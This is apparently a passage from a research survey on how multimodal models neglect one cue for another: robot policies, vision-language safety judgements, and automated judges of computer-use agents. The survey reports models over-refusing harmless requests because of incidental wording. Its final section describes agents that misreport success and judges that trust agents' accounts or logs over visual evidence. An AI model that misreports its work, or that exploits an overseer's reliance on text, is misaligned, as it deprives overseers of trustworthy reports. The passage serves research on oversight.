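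Lian and colleagues also argue that such data prevent a policy from learning to depend on the instruction. This does not follow, because if each scene has one instruction and each instruction has one scene, either one identifies the task. A policy could choose the task from the words, use the camera only to guide the arm, and fit the demonstrations equally well. The results for π0 suggest that something like this can happen. With instructions, π0 scored at least 85% on every suite, but without them it failed most of the time, even where the scene was enough to identify the task. However, empty instructions are unfamiliar input for a trained policy, which may explain some of the drop.

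Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained policies on two larger and more varied datasets and tested them in SimplerEnv, a different simulator. The policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded, which they present as the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But an ordinary policy, trained on the same data with instructions, succeeded 55.2% of the time, so it had probably learned to use them.

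### Swapping the instruction

An instruction that names a different task is a better test than an empty one, because it shows which cue the robot follows. Xie and Alanwar, whose ruler experiment tested how vision-language models weigh text and images, also ran this test on robot policies. They arranged the scene for one LIBERO task and gave the robot the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. The simulator checked the goals of all the tasks, so they could record which task the robot completed first. They also degraded the instructions in steps, from a paraphrase down to random letters and an empty string.

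The experiments included 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target item has its own set of surrounding items, so the layout identifies the target. The tasks in LIBERO-Spatial all have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so there was no instruction to swap.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
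|---|---|---|
| Goal, swapped instruction: completes the instructed task | 97 | 97 |
| Object, swapped instruction: completes the instructed task | 0–1 | 28 |
| Object, swapped instruction: completes the scene's usual task | 97–100 | 30 |
| Object, unreadable instruction: completes the usual task | 97–100 | 62–72 |
| Spatial, unreadable instruction: completes the usual task | 61–64 | 76–79 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always followed the instruction where it needed to, and almost never did elsewhere. These results came from separate versions of the policy, each trained on one suite, but a single version trained on all four followed 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and none in LIBERO-Object. That version could clearly read instructions, and a single low weight on language can't explain the difference because the sentences were equally clear in both suites. The policy had learned to use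 the instruction only in some scenes, much as the jointly trained networks of Huang and colleagues neglected a modality only for some classes.

The layout is also enough to identify the task in LIBERO-Spatial, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by more than a third when the instruction became unreadable. It then succeeded almost always on some tasks and almost never on others, so it had come to depend on the redundant instruction for part of the suite.

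The LIBERO-Goal result has held up well. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of swap on eight policies in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. The policies completed the named task in 76% to 99% of episodes and the original task in none. This rules out the general claim that robot policies ignore language.

The result for π0.5 in LIBERO-Object is harder to interpret, because the robot completed neither task in 42% of episodes. Xie and Alanwar suggest that this policy still gave the redundant instruction enough weight to cause trouble when the cues conflicted. But the robot may have failed in some episodes because it couldn't make the right movements. In six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target item is in the same place in every standard test. When Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm without changing the instruction, the success rate of π0.5 at its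 default settings fell from 86% to 40%. A policy that understood a swapped instruction could therefore still fail to pick up an item from an unfamiliar place.

The 28% figure also depends on which version of π0.5 researchers test. Fang and colleagues made similar swaps with an official version and found that it completed the instructed task in only 5.8% of episodes and the usual task in 66.8%. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.0% and 97.6%, closely match those of Xie and Alanwar.

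### Instructions as labels for familiar movements

In the same test by Fang and colleagues, π0 never completed the task described in the new instruction. The policy did need an instruction, since it had failed most of the time without one.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found a similar weakness in π0.5. They wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO's existing layouts. Its success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. π0.5 succeeded 29.3% of the time when the instruction changed which object to move, but failed in all 260 episodes when it changed where to put the object. Hou and Zhao conclude that current policies largely ignore language, but a success rate doesn't show what the robot did when it failed.

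Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed instructions or object positions in 381 trials with π0.5 and classified each movement. In 69% of trials, the robot performed a behaviour it had learned in training. This was usually the scene's original task, but in 15% of trials it was a different trained task. The robot followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27% of trials and moved incoherently in 4%. The switches to a different trained task suggest that the policy was not ignoring the instruction.

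Chen and colleagues call this instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar movement, and the camera then guides the arm through it. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot tracked the shifted position accurately but reached for the object that was now in the target's usual place. It used vision to steer, but not to find the object named in the instruction.

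They found signs of this selection inside the policy. For 45 trials in which the robot had switched to another trained task, they compared the internal state produced by the given instruction with the states produced by the ten trained instructions in the same scene. In 34 of these trials, the closest match was the task the robot had performed, whereas a simple comparison of the wording identified that task in 22. When they replaced the internal state during one task with a state from another, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls. The replacement state contained information from the other task's image as well as its instruction, so this result does not isolate the effect of language.

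The way people record demonstrations may encourage such binding. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) points out that the robot's actions change throughout a demonstration while the instruction stays the same. The policy may therefore learn to use language mainly to identify the task, and not learn how words should change a movement.

If a policy treats an instruction as a label, small changes in wording could affect it more than they should. Ide and colleagues found this in two of the eight policies they tested. One of them, SmolVLA, obeyed 83% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal, but adding two irrelevant words, such as "instead presumably", to the correct instruction cut its success from 78% to 16%. Obeying a familiar instruction is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands it.

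The same sensitivity affects results on an existing benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*. Most of its instructions accidentally ended with technical settings, including the instructions in its tests of lighting and camera position. Removing this text raised the success rates of the two SmolVLA policies by as much as 52 points, but changed those of the other eight policies tested by at most 8. For sensitive policies, some of the apparent visual weakness was therefore a reaction to the stray text.

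### Removing the competing object

Fang and colleagues tested whether a familiar object draws the robot away from the instruction by removing the usual target from the scene and leaving the new instruction unchanged. The share of episodes in which the gripper touched the correct object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three policies, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

The policies had no further training, so they already had some ability to follow the instructions they had been neglecting. Their improvement resembles the recovery that the comparator hypothesis predicts when a competing cue loses its influence. However, a scene with fewer objects also gives a policy fewer wrong objects to choose. Removing an object that had never been a target would show how much of the improvement came from having fewer objects.

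The conflict can also make a policy worse at following instructions when the image changes less obviously. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy made clearly different movements for two opposite instructions when each came with its usual image. With a different image of the same scene, the movements were hard to tell apart.

### Markers placed in the robot's view

Policies can also ignore visual cues. In *LIBERO-VIFO*, Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) added arrows, signs, written notes and other markers to the camera images of seven policies. When the marker and the instruction indicated different tasks, no policy completed the marker's task. Without an instruction, the policies completed it in 32% to 60% of episodes.

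Qian and colleagues take the second result as evidence that policies can act on markers alone, which would be a security risk if a stranger placed one in view. But the scene may already have suggested the task, so the markers may have contributed nothing. With a marker and no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.8% of the time and π0.5 49.7%. With neither, they averaged 69.1% and 51.7% in the tests by Fang and colleagues. A control with the same scenes and no markers would show whether the markers had any effect.

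Ignoring a marker is also correct when the user has given a different instruction. To test whether cue competition makes a policy ignore a marker, researchers have to include the marker in the training data and control which other cues predict the task.

### The coloured square

Xie and Alanwar came closest to doing this. They fine-tuned two copies of the base OpenVLA model on 428 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal. The base model had already learned from robot demonstrations with instructions. For one copy, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The other copy saw the same demonstrations without squares.

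After 15,005 training steps, both copies received swapped instructions. The copy trained with squares was shown the colour of the scene's original task, but it followed the conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control.

The policy had apparently learned almost nothing about the square. The tests with unreadable instructions show this more clearly, because the square was then the only sign of the task. In those tests, the policy completed the task that the square indicated in 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of at most 5 percentage points in any test.

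Information collapse does not fully explain this result. Once every image contained a square, the image fully predicted the instruction, so the conditional mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, was zero. The policy could then have ignored the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did in LIBERO-Object, but it ignored the square instead. Redundancy in the data allows a policy to ignore a cue, but something else determines which cue it ignores.

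Xie and Alanwar attribute the outcome to what the base model had already learned. It could connect instructions with actions, so the policy could use that connection to fit the demonstrations before it learned about the square. They think the policy relies on the layout in LIBERO-Object because the vision encoder already represents it. Another possible reason is that a robot needs the layout to guide its arm anyway, and the same visual features can also identify the task. A square in the corner doesn't help with movement, so the policy would have to learn a separate use for it.

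### What a proof of blocking would need

In both the square experiment and Kamin's, the learner had already trained with one cue before a second was added, and it hardly responded to the second cue alone. But Kamin's noise already predicted the shock when the light first appeared, while the base model still had to learn the LIBERO-Goal tasks, so its prediction error was probably large at the start of fine-tuning. Both cues could have reduced that error, and the instruction may have done so faster, which would be overshadowing, perhaps helped by the earlier training.

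The experiment also does not show that the policy could have learned to use the square under easier conditions, because no group learned the square without a useful instruction. The square covered about 1.6% of one camera's image, and the researchers did not vary its size or position. They also used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This might have been enough to adapt an existing connection between words and movements but not to build a new one between the coloured square and movements.

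An experiment with a more noticeable cue had the opposite result. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations from a real robot arm. One camera viewpoint always appeared with one object and its instruction, and a second viewpoint with a different object and instruction. When the robot received the second instruction while the camera was at the first viewpoint, it tended to perform the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of tests with such new combinations. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75% and removed the shortcut, which suggests that the pairing of viewpoint and task had caused the robot to ignore the instruction.

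π0's earlier training on large robot datasets gave the instruction an advantage here too, but this time the policy relied on the visual cue. Changing the viewpoint alters almost the whole image, so salience may explain the difference. In simulation, Xing and colleagues found that policies relied more on the viewpoint when the two sets of viewpoints were further apart. They used low-rank fine-tuning for π0 in those simulations, so the method does not always prevent a policy from learning a visual shortcut. These results can't be compared closely with those for the square, because the studies used different policies and numbers of tasks.

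The order of training may also matter for other parts of the network. *APT* (2026) argues that policies learn to rely on visual shortcuts when developers attach an untrained action-producing component to the vision-language model and train the two together.

Three groups trained with the same squares could separate the possible explanations.

| Instructions in earlier robot training | Instructions during fine-tuning | What the group tests |
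|---|---|---|
| matched to the demonstrations | matched | whether the policy neglects the square, as in the existing experiment |
| matched to the demonstrations | blank | whether the policy can learn the square at all |
| shuffled between demonstrations | matched | whether the neglect depends on earlier learning about instructions |

If the second group also failed to use the square, the cue would be too hard to learn with this method, and we could infer nothing about competition from the existing result. If the second group learned the square but the first and third did not, the instruction would have overshadowed it. Blocking predicts that the third group would learn more about the square than the first, because the third group's earlier training was just as long but gave the instructions no predictive value.

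## Safety judgements that miss the deciding evidence

When a user sends a photograph of a traffic light and asks "Can I cross now?", the safe answer depends on the colour of the light. The question and a photograph of a red light are each harmless, but a model that answers "yes" to the two together could get someone killed. A filter that looks only for harmful wording would not catch this error.

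### Requests that give away the danger

In many safety tests for vision-language models, the request already describes what is dangerous in the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual safety information leakage in *VLSBench*, and give the example of a gambling scene paired with a request about an online gambling site. They measured it by running a safety judge, a model that labels inputs safe or unsafe, on four existing tests. With the images, the judge labelled between 31% and 91% of the examples unsafe. With only the text, it labelled nearly all of these unsafe too, and the difference was below 1 percentage point in every test.

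This method may overstate the leakage, since a judge that ignores images would also give the same label with and without them. In the SafeBench test, every image contains a written harmful request, but the judge labelled only 55% of the examples unsafe. GPT-4o labelled 75% unsafe, and removing the images made a difference of 5 points when it was the judge.

A training experiment by Hu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained to refuse harmful requests using either text alone or images and text. They tested these models on SafeBench and on their own VLSBench, which has 2,241 image-request pairs. To build VLSBench, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests so that the wording no longer revealed the danger, then filtered the results by machine and by hand.

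| Safety training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safe responses on SafeBench (%) | Safe responses on VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 96.4 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning on images and text | 99.2 | 21.3 |
| Preference training, images removed | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Preference training, images included | 96.6 | 27.0 |

A model could learn nearly everything it needed for SafeBench without seeing images, but images made a clear difference on VLSBench. The fairest comparison is between the two preference-trained versions, because they learned from the same kind of examples, one with images and one without.

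A high score on VLSBench is weak evidence that a model uses the image. Refusals and warnings both count as safe, and every example is dangerous, so a model that warned about everything would score 100%. On a sample of 200 examples, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe responses to 16.0% with the images and 29.5% without them. Text-only training raised its score on the full test from 13.8% to 67.4%, not far below the 78.4% it reached with image-text training. The model may have applied what it learned from text to the images, or become more cautious about everything. Testing it on the same requests with harmless images would distinguish these two explanations.

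### Why leaked danger favours neglect

Suppose every dangerous picture in the training data comes with dangerous wording, and every harmless picture with harmless wording. The image is then redundant. The language model has often learned to refuse dangerous wording before it receives any images, so little prediction error remains from which it could learn what a dangerous picture looks like. It also learns to answer harmlessly worded questions as usual, which is the wrong response to the question about crossing the road.

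However, Hu and colleagues measured leakage in tests, and training data may differ. The preference-trained model did learn something from its images, so any competition was incomplete. Nobody trained a comparison model on the same images with wording that revealed nothing, so the experiment can't show how much more the model would have learned without the leakage.

### Wording that triggers refusal

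Safety training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of wording unrelated to danger. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that some incidental wording in a widely used image-text safety dataset occurred mostly with refusals. After fine-tuning on this data, a LLaVA model refused 4.5% of harmless requests in their original form but 92% when they contained such wording. Without this fine-tuning, the model refused 0.4% in both cases. The experiment varied the wording but not the picture, so it shows that an irrelevant text cue strongly affected refusals, but not that the cue reduced the image's influence.

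In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in text-only models. They removed the harmful intention from training requests and kept the harmless remainder, such as a request for help making a video. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After safety training that also included ordinary harmless requests, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when the researchers reworded the requests and dropped much of their original content.

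Here the model has learned an unwanted response to a redundant cue, rather than neglecting one. The harmful intention and the harmless wording occurred together in training, and the model came to respond to both, as the rats in Kamin's control group learned to fear both the light and the noise. Suppose that the intention and the wording are equally salient and each has reached a strength of 0.5. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, examples in which the wording appears without the intention and gets an ordinary answer should reduce the wording's strength towards zero. The intention's strength then has to rise towards 1 to keep predicting refusal.

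In a similar experiment, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that closely matched the wording of the harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. But the model also answered 8.0% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% after the usual safety training, so the expected improvement in handling harmful intention did not appear. The comparison is a poor test of that prediction, because the model with the usual training also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and would have refused most harmful requests whatever it had learned about them.

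Refusal may spread to harmless prompts partly because they are similar to harmful ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a weight update that makes refusal more likely for a harmful prompt has the same effect on harmless prompts with similar representations. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the training answers also contribute, because formulaic refusal statements make models more sensitive to superficial wording.

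### Safe responses without the right evidence

If wording can trigger a refusal, a model may respond safely without having noticed the danger. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) designed a test to distinguish safety based on evidence from what they call accidental safety. Its 1,181 scenarios, drawn from publicly available safety datasets, each pair an image with a request. They cover subjects such as physical hazards, fraud and health, and some only look dangerous. The correct response may be to answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse.

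Li and Liu first record each model's ordinary reply to each scenario. In a separate prompt, they ask it to report the relevant evidence in the text and the image, how the two combine, and what a safe response would be. Finally, they test it on 2,452 altered versions of the scenarios, most of which remove or replace the evidence that determined the correct response. GPT-5.4 grades the results against reference answers that it largely wrote. In a sample of 200, its grades matched human grades for 92.5% of the ordinary replies and 84.3% of the evidence reports.

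| Model | Appropriate reply (%) | Evidence score (%) | Changed from unsafe to safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.8 | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.9 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 69.1 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 | 66.8 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.2 | 46.1 | 39.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 35.6 | 56.0 | 35.2 |
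| InternVL3-8B | 33.4 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 31.0 | 69.9 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.6 | 21.4 | 30.4 |

The last column counts cases where a model treated the original as dangerous and the version without the danger as safe. Scores for appropriate replies are low because of excessive caution as well as unsafe answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave the fewest unsafe answers but refused too readily in 29.6% of scenarios.

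Across all models, 9.8% of replies were appropriate and came with a mostly correct evidence report. Another 29.8% were appropriate, but their reports had an important error or omission. Li and Liu conclude that correct behaviour occurs about three times as often without adequate evidence as with it.

"Accidental" is too strong a word for all of those replies. A model may use evidence that it fails to report in answer to a separate prompt, and evidence that it reports correctly may not have influenced its reply. The altered scenarios are a better check. They suggest that most cautious replies depended on some of the evidence, since a fixed habit of refusing would not change when the danger was removed. When Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision treated the original as dangerous, it changed its response to the altered version in 96.4% of cases. Its overall score was low because it had recognised only 37.0%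 of the dangers. The lowest rate of change was 74.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

About 63% of the altered versions changed the wording of the request or its stated purpose, so a model that ignored the image and reacted to certain words would often change its response correctly. Li and Liu do not give separate scores for changes to the image.

Their results also provide little sign that models neglect the image more than the text. The models' average score was 71.1% for reporting visual evidence and 71.4% for reporting textual evidence, but 43.6% for explaining how the two combine. They often recognised both parts but not what they meant together. Some models also judged better when asked to analyse a scenario than when replying to a user. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision chose the correct type of response 51.1% of the time in its analyses and 31.0% in its ordinary replies.

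### When the picture sets the tone

The image can also have too much influence. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies advice that is reasonable for most people but dangerous for a particular user, such as recommending baklava to someone with a nut allergy. Its benchmark combines 584 real images with generated requests and user profiles to make 5,181 scenarios in 12 areas, such as health, finance and caregiving. Eight models, including GPT-5, replied without asking for more information 86% to 99% of the time. None scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any area.

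The researchers hid the user's profile from these models, and every model's score improved when they supplied it. The score also rewards advice tailored to the user, which a model can't give without knowing who the user is. The models' main failure was therefore that they didn't ask for the missing information. Despite the title, they did not neglect the cues they had about the user.

The claim that vision dominates comes from a comparison of emotional tone. Sun and colleagues labelled each image and each request positive, neutral or negative. Safety scores differed more between positive and negative images than between positive and negative requests. Negative images raised the score whatever the tone of the request, and positive images seemed to weaken the models' response to negative wording.

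But the two comparisons are unequal. The researchers paired each image with requests in all three tones, so they could vary the tone of the text while keeping the picture the same. To vary the tone of the image, they had to compare different pictures, which may also have differed in how dangerous the situation was. They also wrote the requests so that the wording would not reveal the risk. One would therefore expect the image to have a larger effect even on a model that weighs both inputs sensibly.

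They then examined two Gemma 3 models, using 2,000 pairs of inputs that had the same text but different images. Copying internal activity between the inputs in each pair showed that the image's effect entered the text positions in early layers and reached the answer mainly through them. This shows how visual information reaches the answer, but not that the image suppresses a warning in the text, because both inputs had the same text.

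### Dangers that models can see

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, provide the best evidence on whether models miss dangers because they fail to perceive them. They made 60 pairs of images that are identical except for one small region. For instance, a traffic light changes from green to red, or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer. Both images in a pair come with the same request, which doesn't reveal the danger. For each pair, they asked three models whether the combination of image and request was safe, and also asked a simple question about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red.

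Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered the simple question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both images correctly in only 28, 15 and 23 pairs respectively. Together, they called a dangerous image safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases the model answered the question about the dangerous detail correctly.

Poor vision therefore explains a minority of the failures, although the simple question may make perception look better than it is. Asking whether the light is red directs the model to the light, whereas a pedestrian's question does not. Guessing would also be right half the time.

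The researchers examined the models' internal activity in 59 of the 61 cases, those where the model had also called the harmless image safe. Activity in the changed region differed between the two images as much as it did when the models judged correctly, so the dangerous detail was represented there as usual. But with the safety question, activity at the text positions after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as much as in correctly judged pairs, compared with 75% to 85% with the simple question about the same images. The models could pass the detail on to the text positions, but often failed to when the question was about safety.

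Strengthening the attention from these text positions to selected parts of the image recovered 32 of the 59 missed dangers without any training. Other adjustments, such as a stricter threshold for calling something safe, recovered at most 18. The comparator hypothesis predicts a similar recovery when a competing cue loses its influence. No competing cue lost its influence here, so the result does not show that the wording had suppressed the image.

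### Which explanation fits

These three models miss dangers more often because they fail to use available evidence when answering than because they fail to perceive it. This doesn't establish that they weigh evidence poorly, because a detail can't be weighed properly at the text positions if it never reaches them. In Sun and colleagues' study, the missing user profile explains much of the low score. *EviSafe* mixes several kinds of failure, and its separate scores point most clearly to difficulty combining the text and the image.

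Lack of knowledge could explain some of the dangers that attention did not recover. A model may identify a detergent pod but have no information that a child might eat it. Researchers could test this by describing the picture in words, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did for another set of pairs, in which the image stayed the same and one word of the request changed. With captions, the models judged 42, 38 and 24 of 57 pairs correctly, almost as many as the 43, 39 and 28 with the images. The same control on the missed dangers would show whether the model lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

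None of the studies isolates cue competition during training. The following controls would separate it from the other explanations, provided that each dangerous picture has a closely matched harmless version. Otherwise, a model could succeed by warning about everything.

| Control | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an open description of the picture | the description omits the danger | the model did not notice it |
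| State the danger in words | the model still calls it safe | the model lacks the knowledge |
| Redirect attention to the image without training | the model now recognises the danger | the model had learned the cue but did not use it |
| Train two copies on the same pictures, with revealing wording for only one | that copy misses more dangers when the wording is neutral | the wording competed with the image in training |

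The last control adapts the two-copy experiment suggested earlier for visual questions. To test for blocking, researchers could start with Hu and colleagues' text-trained LLaVA, which has already been through the first phase. They could continue training it on pictures paired with requests that reveal the danger, and give the same examples to a copy that had equally long text training unrelated to danger. If blocking occurs, the model with the earlier safety training should then recognise fewer dangers from the pictures alone than the other copy.

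## Automated overseers that rely on text

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's work. After a computer-use agent (a model that operates software by clicking and typing) tries to book a table or edit a spreadsheet, a second model, the overseer, decides whether it succeeded. These verdicts become benchmark scores and sometimes rewards for training the agent. The overseer usually receives the user's instruction, a log of the agent's actions, some screenshots and the agent's written account. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), such accounts are often optimistic. An agent may report that it clicked a button when the screen shows the click missed.

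### How an overseer could learn to trust the account

Suppose developers train an overseer on past runs with known verdicts, and the agent's account is right in 95% of them. The screenshots always show the truth but take longer to learn from. The overseer soon learns to follow the account with 95% confidence.

Because the two cues share an error signal, the training update for the screenshots on each run is proportional to the probability of a wrong verdict. This probability is 0.5 on every run at the start of training. Suppose the account is right 95% of the time. Once the overseer has learned to follow it, the probability of a wrong verdict is 0.05 when the account is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, which averages 0.095. The average update for the screenshots is then about a fifth of its initial size, and half of it comes from the 5% of runs in which the account is wrong. The update falls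 to about a twenty-fifth of its initial size if the account is right 99% of the time, and the screenshots are redundant if the account is always right.

The overseer might therefore give the screenshots little weight when an agent wrongly reports success. This is an inference from how networks learn, since nobody seems to have trained overseers on agents' accounts whose reliability was controlled. Many overseers are also general-purpose models that developers prompt but don't train for oversight, so their trust in agents' accounts would have to come from other training. If the argument is right, removing the images should reduce accuracy only slightly on data like the training data, and overseers should be much less accurate where the text misleads.

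### Reward models that barely need the picture

Both predictions hold for the multimodal reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025). A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models or to choose between answers. The researchers built their reward models by training a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters separately on three datasets. Each example has an image, a question and two written answers, one of them marked as better. The written answer corresponds to the agent's account. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the dataset used for training.

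| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The images were almost redundant in POVID, which created its worse answers by inserting errors into good ones. These errors often added details irrelevant to the question, and a model can learn to penalise such details without checking the image.

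When the researchers tested each model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. To test whether text shortcuts were responsible, they trained a text-only model on the same data and separated the test examples it got right from those it got wrong. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. Some of this gap may exist because ambiguous or mislabelled examples are hard for any model. A reward model that always agreed with the text-only model would show a gap of 100 points, so reliance on text was strong but incomplete.

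Li and colleagues then retrained the reward models, giving more weight to examples that the text-only model found hard. Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose to 78.5%, and the gap between the two groups of examples shrank. The images were unchanged, so the models could learn more from them when fewer of the heavily weighted examples could be judged from the text alone. This comes close to showing that cues compete during training, although the new weights also favoured hard examples in general.

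### Judges of computer-use agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 automated judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it accepted had failed. In one such run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed.

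The researchers also removed evidence from a judge based on GPT-4o mini. The judge always received the agent's reasoning and actions, while the final page was supplied as a screenshot, as structured text, in both forms or not at all. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes recognised, was 70.6 with both versions and 66.7 with neither, so the agent's reasoning and actions were enough for most of the score. The final page may have added little information in many runs, or the judge may have made little use of it.

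Screenshots mattered much more in a test that didn't include an agent's account. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks. Swapping the instructions within each pair turns each successful recording into a failure that still looks complete. In one example, the instruction is to draw a triangle in a logo, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon.

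Without the instruction, the judge Qwen 3.6 27B accepted nearly every recording. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it accepted 181 of 273 failures. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. With complete recordings, it reached 77.6% on the harder tasks and 96.0% on the easier ones, although these were different sets of examples. The contrast with *AgentRewardBench* would be expected if an account makes screenshots nearly redundant, but the two studies used different judges, tasks and scores.

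Trust in the agent's account can't explain every wrong acceptance. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges screenshots and descriptions of the actions but no text written by the agent. Across 14 model configurations, the judges recognised only 34% to 78% of failed runs. The researchers call this tendency to accept failed runs agreement bias. Every configuration recognised more failures when it first had to describe what a good run would look like, so the models had relevant knowledge that they had not been using.

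A comparison in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the agent's account matters less for some judges. It tested two older judging systems, both running on GPT-5.2. WebVoyager reads the agent's final answer, while WebJudge leaves it out because the agent may have made it up. WebVoyager accepted 10% and 28% of failed runs in two datasets, and WebJudge accepted 7% and 26%. The systems differ in other ways too, but leaving out the final answer clearly did not stop WebJudge from accepting failed runs.

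### Changing the log and keeping the video

The most direct test keeps the visual evidence fixed and changes only the text. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) used 109 short videos made by an AI system asked to show two events, such as picking up a mug and then drinking. In 59 videos, the second event was visibly missing. Judges had to decide whether the second event happened, with or without a log that recorded it as having happened. The table shows how often they wrongly decided that it happened in those 59 videos.

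| Judge | No log (%) | Log reports success (%) | Same log, told to use only the frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 78 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 90 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 14 | 12 |

Without a log, the three Qwen judges also accepted 82% to 96% of the videos that did show the event. They had learned to use the frames, but followed the log instead when they had one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which Xu tested on fewer videos, were as steady as GPT-5.4-mini, so reliance on the log is not inevitable.

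The log in this test included a line stating that a check had confirmed the event. Trusting such a line is reasonable if the checker is reliable. In a later simulation, the log contained only the plan and a note that the video tool had run successfully. Its contents would have been the same whether or not the event appeared in the video, but the judge still accepted 72% of the failed videos.

Logs had much less effect when the frames clearly showed a different action. In videos of real people, a log supporting the wrong action raised the rate of wrong acceptances by at most 20 percentage points. A judge that adds the log's evidence to the evidence from the frames would behave this way. Suppose the log adds 3 to the log-odds of acceptance. If the frames alone give a failed video an 18% chance of acceptance, the log raises it to 82%. If the frames give it a 0.25% chance, the log raises it only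 to about 5%. A test with obvious failures could therefore miss a judge's strong reliance on text.

The largest Qwen judge was also much less affected by other text. It accepted 17% of the failed videos when a narration described the missing event, and 10% when subtitles did. A general preference for text can't explain this difference. Xu attributes it to a learned trust in tool logs, which fits the argument about redundancy if logs were usually right in training, but the experiment did not vary the judges' training. Researchers could do so by adapting the earlier two-copy experiment. They would train two overseers, shuffling the accounts between runs for one of them, and then test both on screenshots alone.

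### Text priority by design

Developers sometimes tell the overseer to prioritize text. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tells its judge to treat the record of messages and actions as primary evidence and screenshots as secondary. A judge that follows these instructions may neglect a screenshot even if its training gave images plenty of weight.

Text can also determine which images a judge examines. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions to choose the steps most likely to contain evidence, then looks at the screenshots from those steps and can request more. If the agent's reasoning is misleading, the judge could miss the screenshot that shows the mistake. The judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the state of the software matched them on 113.

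Part of that difference may arise because some evidence never appears in a screenshot. A spreadsheet can look correct on screen even though the agent never saved the file, and an overseer that sees only the screenshot would have to guess, even if it weighed its inputs perfectly. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore argues that judges should gather their own observations, for example by reopening files.

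### A safety judge for robots

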